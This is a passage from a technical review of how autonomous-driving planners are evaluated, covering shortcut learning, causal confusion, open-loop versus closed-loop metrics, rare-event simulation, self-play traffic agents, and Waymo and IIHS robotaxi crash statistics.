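Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians and ran each scene with and without each one to get a true answer for each deletion. The simulated pedestrian often took a different path when more than two supposedly irrelevant neighbours disappeared together. When the researchers removed irrelevant neighbours one at a time, recent prediction networks were already fairly stable. The networks had more trouble with indirect influence, such as a slow walker who makes someone else step into the pedestrian's way. The simulated pedestrians follow much simpler rules than drivers, so the size of the effect may differ on roads. Still, the 25–38% figure probably overstates how much irrelevant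 road users distort the predictions.

### Good scores without looking at the road

A planner can score well in an open-loop test without using any information about other road users. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained a small network called Ego-MLP that receives only the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration and turning angle, and a driving command. They compared it on the nuScenes dataset with UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end systems that process camera images:

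| Planner | Inputs | Distance from recorded path | Paths that hit something | Paths that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and ego motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras and ego motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | Ego motion and command | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | Ego motion | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

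Ego-MLP, which could not see the road, did about as well on the two usual measures, distance and collisions, as the best systems that could. Most of the driving in nuScenes is straight ahead, so a car's current motion is usually a good predictor of where it will be in three seconds. A measure can show that a planner ignores its surroundings only if the score depends on them. On the measure that the researchers added, shown in the last column, Ego-MLP did clearly worse than UniAD.

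Li and colleagues also tested which inputs VAD relied on. When they replaced all its camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect objects, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set the car's speed to 100 metres per second in its input, the paths became absurd. VAD's perception modules could identify other vehicles, and a probe would presumably have found that information too, but its planned paths depended mostly on the car's own speed.

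### Copying the reaction without its cause

The ego vehicle's motion is such a good predictor partly because it already reflects the driver's reaction to the scene. If the car is slowing down, the driver has probably seen a reason to slow down. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) shows that a network trained by behaviour cloning can drive worse when it receives more information, because it may learn to rely on a consequence of the driver's decision instead of the cause.

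The standard example is a camera image that includes the brake light on the dashboard. Suppose a driver brakes once a minute, for two seconds, and the network makes ten decisions per second. That gives 600 decisions a minute, 20 of which are to brake. A network that brakes whenever the light was on a moment earlier makes two mistakes a minute, one when the driver starts braking and one when the driver stops braking, so it agrees with the driver 99.7% of the time. But when this network controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes. If something else turned the light on, the network would never release the brake.

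*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the difference in probabilities. In the recordings, the probability of braking is close to 1 when the light is on:

P(brake | light on) ≈ 1.

If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would be no more likely to brake than usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake),

where "do" means that the light is on because of an intervention. Recordings provide the first probability, but a car that controls its own brakes needs to know the second. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, which explains both the light and the next moment of braking.

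Covering the light would not solve the problem, because the car's deceleration carries much the same information. More recordings of the same kind would contain the same correlation, and only the first moment of each braking manoeuvre would train the network to detect the hazard. De Haan and colleagues instead propose interventions, in which the network either acts in the environment or queries the expert, to find out which inputs determine the right action.

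The scaling experiments may have this problem too. Naumann and colleagues left out the car's past path because it predicts the future so strongly, but they kept its current acceleration, which can show that the driver has begun to brake. Zheng and colleagues say causal confusion is a likely reason their networks' compliance with traffic rules improved only erratically as the data grew.

### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

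Baniodeh and colleagues found that Waymo's networks drove better in simulation as their open-loop scores improved, and concluded that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. A reliable proxy would be useful because scoring predictions against recordings (open-loop) is much faster than simulating drives (closed-loop). But several other studies found that the two kinds of score were poorly related.

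Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, used published results to compare seven planners' distance from the recorded path with their closed-loop driving scores. UniAD had the smallest distance, at 0.73 metres, but the second-worst driving score, at 38 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, at 66, with a distance of 0.92 metres. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, although the seven pairs of scores it lists give −0.14. With so few planners, neither correlation can be distinguished from chance, and the comparison can't rule out a moderate relationship.

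Other open-loop scores matched closed-loop results much better. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, checks whether a planned four-second path would hit a recorded vehicle or leave the road, and measures how much progress the path makes. Across eight planners, its overall score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress part alone, but only 0.45 for the collision part. All eight planners avoided collisions in at least 97.8% of the NAVSIM tests, so their collision scores differed little, and the closed-loop benchmark also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the most cautious planner, came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalties for slowness, so its lower rank need not mean it was less safe.

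Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because earlier studies compared planners that differed in design, size and loss function, any of which could affect the two scores differently. Their Waymo study varied only the scale of one simple design. The explanation is reasonable for comparisons like Wang and colleagues', since UniAD and Hydra-NeXt have little in common.

It doesn't explain the results of the two studies that also scaled up a single design. Naumann and colleagues measured how far their networks could drive in a simulator before leaving the road. The distance increased until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre, while the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Zheng and colleagues found that safety and comfort in simulation improved quickly at first, but the improvement slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.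 Only their open-loop results followed a power law. Baniodeh and colleagues cite the Zheng paper as finding a power law in both kinds of test, but its revised version reports one only for open-loop tests.

Several differences between the studies could account for this. Waymo enlarged the networks together with the data, whereas the other two teams mainly added data. Network size can't fully explain the difference, though, because a larger network did not remove the plateau in the NVIDIA simulations. Waymo's networks also predict a distribution over movements, while those of Naumann and colleagues produce a single path. Waymo's simulator supplies lists of objects in the same form as the training data. The other two simulators have to generate camera images, and a network may fail because these images look slightly wrong. Naumann and colleagues also tested only two highway scenarios with little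 traffic, and Zheng and colleagues only 100 reconstructed scenes.

Waymo's definition of failure probably strengthens the agreement too. A run fails if the network makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did, even if it drives safely. Open-loop scores also measure similarity to the human driver, so they should agree more closely with this failure rate than with a count of collisions alone. The published results do not separate the three kinds of failure, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

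Guan and colleagues give general reasons to expect open-loop and closed-loop scores to disagree. An open-loop test puts the network only in situations that the human driver reached, so it misses how errors compound. It may also penalise a safe path that the driver did not take. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator and on the software that turns a planned path into steering and braking. Guan and colleagues recommend testing a planner both on real recordings and in a simulator where other road users react. Waymo's results suggest that the open-loop loss may be enough for a developer who is only deciding how large to make a given design, provided that occasional simulated drives confirm that the driving is still improving.

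## Simulation: making rare situations common and other road users react

Developers also use simulators because their recordings contain few dangerous events and the recorded traffic doesn't respond to what the ego vehicle does.

The second gap can ruin even a simple test. Suppose a recording shows the ego vehicle with another car 20 metres behind it, both travelling at a steady 50 km/h. An engineer replays the scene with a new planner, which brakes at 6 m/s² for a child near the kerb and stops after 2.3 seconds. The car behind keeps to its recorded path, reaches the ego vehicle 2.6 seconds after the braking began and drives through it at 50 km/h. A real driver who reacted within a second and braked equally hard would have stopped with at least 6 metres to spare. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares such a test to stepping into a video replay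 in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

One remedy is to make each simulated driver follow a rule. The widely used Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration to

a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²],

where v is its speed, v₀ the driver's preferred speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the gap the driver wants to keep, while a and δ are constants. When s falls below s*, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes. But Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, argue that such drivers are too accommodating, just as replayed ones are too aggressive. A planner that barges into a lane looks safe in IDM traffic because everyone brakes for it.

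### Importance sampling

To estimate how often a car crashes, engineers could simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, 100 million runs produce about 100 crashes. A count of 100 has a random error of about 10, so the estimate is good to about 10%. Importance sampling reaches the same precision with far fewer runs:

1. Change the simulated traffic so that one run in a hundred ends in a crash, for example by making other drivers cut in more often.
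2. Simulate 10,000 runs, which again produce about 100 crashes.
3. Give each crash a weight of 1/10,000, because the change made it 10,000 times as likely. The weighted total is 0.01.
4. Divide by the 10,000 runs to get the original rate of one in a million.

In general, crashes differ in how much more likely the change made them, so each gets its own weight:

crash rate ≈ (1/n)·Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that crashed,

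where n is the number of runs, P(xᵢ) is the probability of run i in ordinary traffic and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the altered traffic. The ratio is a product over time steps. If a driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment and the engineers raise it to 1 in 2, a run in which the driver does so picks up a factor of 1/5,000.

The estimate is right on average only if the altered traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can. Even then, it may miss crashes that the engineers did not make more frequent. Suppose the car also crashes once in a million runs because a lorry sheds its load, and the engineers changed only the cutting in. Ten thousand runs have a 1% chance of including such a crash, so the estimate will almost always be about half the true rate, even though its apparent error is about 10%.

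The weights also depend on P, the model of ordinary traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of these crashes will be about a third of the real one, however many runs the engineers simulate.

### Two ways to search for crashes

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, modelled ordinary traffic from public videos of a Californian motorway. They trained networks to drive so much like the recorded drivers that a second network could not tell the difference. In the simulator, five cars driven by these networks shared 2 kilometres of motorway with the car under test. The software simulated many runs, picked out the most dangerous 1%, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those, and repeated the process. In the resulting runs, the other vehicles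 boxed the car in and those behind it were 20% faster.

The altered traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. To check the method, the team simulated 1.3 million ordinary runs. For the rarest event they tested, a very short time to collision, these runs gave a rate of 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1. The weighted estimate from 100,000 altered runs was compatible with this, at 19.8 per million with a standard error of 8.9. But finding the altered traffic had taken another 500,000 runs, and 600,000 ordinary runs would have given a more precise estimate in this case. For a second, camera-based driving system, the search took only 20,000 runs.

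Speed-ups are much larger in Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The team included Liu and Feng, who named the curse of rarity, and the method applies their proposed remedy. A network learns when one of the surrounding vehicles should make a dangerous move. Dense reinforcement learning discards the moments when no crash is possible within about a second and joins up the rest for training. In a simpler task, where the network only had to maximize crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

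For the actual crash estimate, surrounding vehicles behave as they do in recorded traffic except at the moments the network selects. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the altered traffic caused a crash in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times the ordinary rate. The method was 2,100 times faster, needing about 91,000 runs to match the precision of 190 million ordinary ones. The team also drove a real car on two test tracks and fed it data on virtual vehicles as if its sensors had detected them. The crash rate settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with a calculated 25 million and 21 million for ordinary traffic.

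Feng and colleagues checked the motorway results against 234 million ordinary simulated runs. The weighted rates of each type of crash, the impact speeds and the near misses agreed within the precision of the test. But at the ordinary crash rate, 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes, enough to confirm the overall rate to within about 30% but too few to check uncommon types of crash well.

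Both checks compare a fast simulation with a slow one, so they confirm the sampling but not the traffic model. Feng and colleagues build their traffic model from recordings of ordinary driving and treat its crash rate as representative of the real world. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, a notice from a research centre that funded the work, sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit supply data for simulations at Mcity, one of the two tracks. The sensors measure the paths of real road users, but they cover only a few intersections and so record few crashes.

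### Scoring imitated road users

Unlike a replay, a network that imitates recorded drivers can react to the ego vehicle, and it may behave less predictably than IDM. Montali and colleagues set up a public challenge to measure how realistic such networks are. Each entry receives 1.1 seconds of a scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and produces 32 simulations of the next 8 seconds, each with up to 128 road users.

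The challenge scores simulations by how probable the recording is among them, because comparing each simulated path with the recorded one would penalise reasonable alternatives. For each road user, the scorer makes histograms of nine quantities, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and distance to the road edge. If a car is stationary for a quarter of the time in the simulations, each moment when it stood still in the recording gets a probability of 0.25. The scorer takes the geometric mean of these probabilities over time, then a weighted average of the nine results, in which collisions and leaving the road count double.

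Copying the real recording 32 times scored only 0.722, because even a perfect copy has a spread of speeds over 8 seconds. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645, and vehicles that kept their speed and heading scored 0.287. On the 2024 version of the scale, simple rules come close to the best networks. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a traditional rule-based simulator. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.67 for the rule-based IDM, 0.74 for the imitation network SMART and 0.80 for the recordings, measured on its own selections of scenes.

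A simulator can also score well despite serious faults. The two best entries in 2024 had collisions in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%, although the recorded drivers almost never did either. An engineer who sees a crash in such a simulator has to find out whether the planner or the simulated traffic caused it.

Some teams avoided this by discarding simulated futures that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers, so discarding these futures removes behaviour a planner needs to face. It can also remove collisions the planner itself caused. They acknowledge that the Waymo dataset has few examples of such behaviour, so the challenge mainly tests how realistically ordinary driving is simulated.

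### Drivers that learn from copies of themselves

Self-play needs no recorded actions to imitate. One network controls every vehicle in a scene, starts by driving at random, and improves by trial and error, so the surrounding traffic improves too. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave each vehicle a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and deducted 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. They took the starting positions, goals and roads from the Waymo dataset.

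After a day of training on one graphics processor, the network brought 99.8% of vehicles in 10,000 new scenes to their goals, and 0.44% collided. Both figures include vehicles that began next to their goals and only had to stay there, and without them the success rate was 99.4%. When the team edited 13 scenes to put the goals behind the vehicles, a placement that is rare in the recordings, success fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of further training on the same 13 scenes restored it to 100%. Self-play can therefore still cover some situations poorly, because the recorded starts and goals limit what the network practises.

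The ground truth about human behaviour is missing here too. The reward has no term for which side of the road to use, so identical drivers can settle on habits that work with each other but not with people. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play on maps of a new city to avoid collecting recordings there, but a map doesn't show whether local drivers let others merge.

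Distelzweig and colleagues tested whether drivers trained by self-play cope with other kinds of traffic. Their network caused almost no collisions with other self-play drivers. In IDM traffic, its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high and did not fall steadily over 100 billion training steps. Its overall score in difficult scenes was 59 out of 100 in self-play traffic, 45 in IDM traffic and 37 in replayed traffic. The collision rates are stronger evidence of overfitting than these scores, because a rule-based planner that had not trained in any of this traffic also dropped from 29 to 24 and 21. GigaFlow, an earlier system, reduces the problem by varying the rewards so that the simulated drivers behave differently from one another. It needed 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

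A small amount of human data may also help. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network τ by behaviour cloning on a few recordings, then trained the self-play network π with the loss

L = L_RL + λ·E[D_KL(τ ‖ π)].

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D_KL measures how far the action probabilities of π are from those of τ, averaged over the situations that π gets into. These are the results in 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic:

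| Human driving used | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, SMART | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions include replayed cars running into the ego vehicle from behind, as in the braking example. Collisions also became less severe, with the share that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%. But more vehicles left the road, so the share of runs without any failure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. The drivers became more human-like. They took 64 time steps on average to finish a scene instead of 38, because they no longer rushed, and their realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

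The "30 minutes" covers only the imitated actions. The simulator also took its roads, starting positions and goals from recordings, and these contain information about where people drive.

### Generated camera and laser data

The simulators above mostly represent road users as moving boxes. A planner that works from camera images needs a simulator that also produces images, and ideally laser scans. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates both. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers can change the ego vehicle's driving, the road layout and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into simulated sensor data. The *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), from the British self-driving company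 Wayve, describes a similar generator of controllable driving video.

The general videos help most with appearance. A model that has seen many elephants can probably draw one on a road, even if no Waymo car has encountered one. But there may be very little footage showing how an elephant reacts to an approaching car, or how a driver reacts in a flood. If engineers script the behaviour instead, their own judgement becomes the ground truth.

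Ordinary videos also contain no laser data, so Waymo trains the model to convert what it learned from video into the output of Waymo's own scanners. Waymo can compare a simulated city street with real scans, but it probably has few scans of tornadoes. Its announcement shows striking examples but reports no measurement of how closely they match real events. Footage of a real event is a firmer basis for a simulation, at least for what the event looked like.

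### Do simulators inherit the gaps in their recordings?

The main objection to simulation is that it can only increase the frequency of situations its model already contains. Errors in the recordings also carry over. If offboard labelling smooths sharp braking in the Waymo dataset, as Zhang and colleagues suspected from their helicopter footage, a network that imitates the dataset will also brake too gently. This error won't show in the network's realism score, because the score compares its driving with the same smoothed recordings.

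A search can find combinations of events that nobody planned. In one crash that Feng and colleagues describe, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, which opened a gap that another vehicle moved into 2.8 seconds later. But each surrounding vehicle could only choose among 31 accelerations and two lane changes, so no search could have made one shed its load or drive the wrong way. The study varied traffic and road layout but not weather. Generated scenes widen the range of events and conditions that a simulation can include, but someone still has to request them or design a search that does.

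A better reply would be to show that a simulator predicts real crashes and near misses that its developers did not use to build it. The checks by O'Kelly and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues don't do this. Such a test is possible in principle. Feng and colleagues cite a rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles for average American drivers. At that rate, a fleet would need about 53 million miles to record 100 crashes, enough to check the overall rate to about 10%. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026. Near misses are more common, so they would allow an earlier and more detailed check, but a simulator could predict the number of near misses correctly and still get the number of crashes wrong. Until a simulator passes such a test, its crash rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a planner than for forecasting crashes on the road. Even the comparison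 can mislead if one version benefits more from errors in the traffic model.

Simulation can still expose faults when it gets the frequency of events wrong. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the search can find dangerous scenes even with an inaccurate traffic model. If a planner hits a simulated pedestrian who behaved plausibly, engineers can investigate the collision without knowing how often it would happen in real traffic.

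### From simulated danger to real roads

There is only indirect evidence on whether practising rare events in simulation makes a car better at handling real ones. Some comes from self-play, whose drivers begin at random and meet far more crashes and near misses than any recording contains. In the 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues tested these drivers on the 200 most difficult interactive scenes they could find in real recordings. Those that also trained on some human data had at-fault collisions in 2.1–2.8% of the scenes, more than in ordinary scenes but fewer than SMART, which had imitated 52 days of driving. This suggests that simulated practice helps drivers handle the paths real road users take. The test couldn't show whether it helps with their reactions, because the traffic was a replay.

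In the same study, driving networks trained directly with replayed traffic had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% when they shared the road with copies of themselves. As in the tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the networks did best in the kind of traffic they had trained with. Real traffic differs from both kinds, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results transfer to the road.

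A direct test would be to train the same network with and without simulated rare events, then compare the two versions on real rare events that neither had seen. Feng and colleagues leave training on their generated near misses to future work. Waymo considers closed-loop simulation essential for reinforcement learning, and its experience is some evidence for that view. But a company that improves its sensors, data and simulator together can't tell from its safety record how much the simulated events contributed.

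## Crash statistics from robotaxi fleets

A robotaxi fleet encounters each situation as often as it occurs on the roads the fleet drives, which neither a training set nor a simulator guarantees. Its crash record can therefore show whether gaps in coverage cause harm in practice. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive many miles before their absence is meaningful evidence of safety.

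### How many miles are enough

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of none in n miles is e^(−rn). If a rate is so high that this probability would be below 5%, a record without fatal crashes rules that rate out with 95% confidence. The limit is where

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Zero events in n miles therefore give an upper bound of about 3/n on the true rate.

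In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 (more exactly 2.996) by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far between them. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate a car's safety before its release. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimated the 2025 rate at 1.10 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), which gives 272 million miles.

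Even this would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A single death raises the required distance to about 430 million miles, and estimating a death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, or 8.7 billion miles of driving.

The national rate is also a poor comparison for robotaxis because it includes motorways and country roads. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, leaving out motorways. The rate was about 2.2 per 100 million miles, so 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that a fleet's rate is lower. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in those cities between 2021 and 2024 and had no fatal crashes. By the 3/n rule,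 its true rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver on the surface streets of five metropolitan areas. It still groups fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes because it considers the mileage too small to compare fatal crashes separately. At the human rate, its cars would have been in about 58 crashes of either kind, but they were in three, a reduction of 95%. Because there were so few crashes, that estimate has an uncertainty range of 85% to 99%.

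Crashes with any injury are common enough to break down by type. Waymo publishes the counts and the reductions. The intervals here follow from the counts, treating the human rate as exactly known:

| Crash type, any injury | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–99% |
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
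| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

All crash types together fell by 82%. An earlier peer-reviewed paper from Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), used much the same method on 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

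The smallest improvement over human drivers is in crashes where the robotaxi is hit from behind, probably because a car has little control over the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. The second figure rests on 13 crashes and is compatible with no difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the robotaxi was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge. A car that stops unexpectedly can cause a crash without hitting anything, so some of the crashes from behind may reflect how poorly the robotaxi anticipates other drivers' reactions.

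Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because its cars had none in either city. Over 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. The 8.6 million miles in Atlanta are too few to show any reduction, because the upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22.

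### How Waymo estimates the human rate

Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than motorways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the mileage estimates include both vehicles' miles. It raises the injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

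The correction for unreported crashes matters less than one might expect. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%.

Teoh and colleagues avoided the correction by filtering the robotaxi crashes instead. Companies have to report even very minor contacts to NHTSA, so the researchers read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They rated a call as certain or possible in 22% of the 736 crashes reported by all companies. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes, and their rate was 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60–75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

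The two analyses disagree widely in Austin and San Francisco. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a rate of police-reportable crashes 3% above the human rate, while Waymo lists 84% fewer injury crashes, but the IIHS figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, where they had 25 Waymo crashes, they found a rate only 35% below the human rate. Most of the disagreement over injury crashes in San Francisco comes from the human rates used. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, the two human injury crash rates are nearly the same in Phoenix (1.33 per million miles in both) and Los Angeles (1.69 and 1.73), but in San Francisco Waymo's is 4.56 and the IIHS figure is 1.27. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weights its rate towards the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time.

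Waymo's choice is reasonable, since a car that drives downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But San Francisco then accounts for more than half of all the injury crashes expected at the human rate, with only 30% of the miles. Using the lower IIHS rate for that one city would make the overall reduction about 71%. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers either way, but the exact percentage depends on how finely one breaks down the human crash rate by location.

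Empty cars also lower the injury count. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept had nobody inside, and *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's recent miles in California carried no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates the effect using federal crash reports from several companies. Among comparable crashes, someone was injured in 66% of those involving human drivers, 28% of those involving driverless cars, and 44% of those involving driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in injuries per crash. They can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82%.

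Choosing which human drivers to compare with is harder. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues point out that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes stricter standards, such as the "careful and competent" driver proposed by the safety researcher Phil Koopman. Waymo uses a model of an alert, sober driver in testing, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance claims partly address the problem. In a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models, which have better safety equipment. Newer cars may also have more careful owners, but the study did not isolate sober or attentive drivers.

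Waymo selects and classifies the crashes for its own figures, but it also publishes the underlying files. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* cites this in reply to sceptics, but agrees that outsiders should do more of the analysis. The IIHS study is the best answer so far to the concern that Waymo is assessing itself, although its data end in 2024.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

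American rules require companies to report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the other companies do not, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash. Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 53 crashes in the IIHS sample. Ten of them were possibly serious enough to report to the police, which would be an excellent record if its cars had driven 50 million miles but a terrible one if they had driven half a million.

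Tesla's robotaxis fall under the same rules, so their crash counts have the same problem. Figures for Tesla's privately owned cars are not a substitute, because a driver has to supervise those cars and can prevent a crash by taking over. Chinese operators such as Baidu drive mainly in China, outside the American reporting system, and none of the studies here covers that driving. A fair comparison would require their crashes and miles for each city, and a human crash rate for the same streets.

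Waymo's results don't show how safe other companies' robotaxis are. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) could compare Waymo with Cruise, which has since closed, in San Francisco because California's regulators had collected mileage from both. Cruise had a higher crash rate, although each company had driven only about a million driverless miles or less.

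Jang included companies that publish no mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Every rear-end crash between two cars has one that strikes and one that is struck, so among human drivers the ratio of striking to struck cars is 1. Among driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes, it was 0.12, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23. Leaving out Waymo gives 0.14, but the interval widens to between 0 and 0.45. Most of the remaining crashes were Cruise's, so this result is weak evidence about companies operating now. A low ratio could also mean that driverless cars brake in ways that get them hit more often.

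The crash reports are a form of ground truth written by the companies involved. Jang used a language model to classify the written descriptions and checked the results against separate fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the company's description. These label errors are systematic because they favour the company that wrote the description, so Jang calculated the ratio from the points of contact. In another check, the model classified 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment as too minor to report to the police, because the descriptions didn't mention the airbag.

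### Failing every time with a good average

A fleet's crash rate is a sum over situations,

crash rate = Σ fᵢ·pᵢ,

where fᵢ is how often situation i arises per mile and pᵢ is the probability that it ends in a crash. If fᵢ is small enough, pᵢ can be 1 without visibly changing the total.

Suppose a person lies in the road at night, in dark clothing, once in every 100 million miles. Human drivers hit the person one time in ten, and the fleet does so every time. For everything else, take the injury-crash rates from Waymo's data:

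| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| All other situations | 377 | 67 |
| Person lying in the road | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 377.1 | 68 |

The fleet is ten times as dangerous as human drivers in this situation, yet it has 82% fewer injury crashes overall. That figure would be the same if the fleet handled the situation perfectly. If every such collision is fatal, the failure causes one death per 100 million miles, nearly as many as American drivers cause in all situations combined. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would cause an average of 2.7 of these deaths, with a 7% chance of causing none.

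Waymo's record limits how common such failures can be. Its cars had three serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the true rate is unlikely to be above one in about 31 million miles. Situations in which the cars always cause a serious injury are therefore probably rarer than that, even combined, on the streets where they drive. This is evidence of good coverage, but it doesn't show how the cars would handle situations that arise once in a billion miles, or only in places they don't go.

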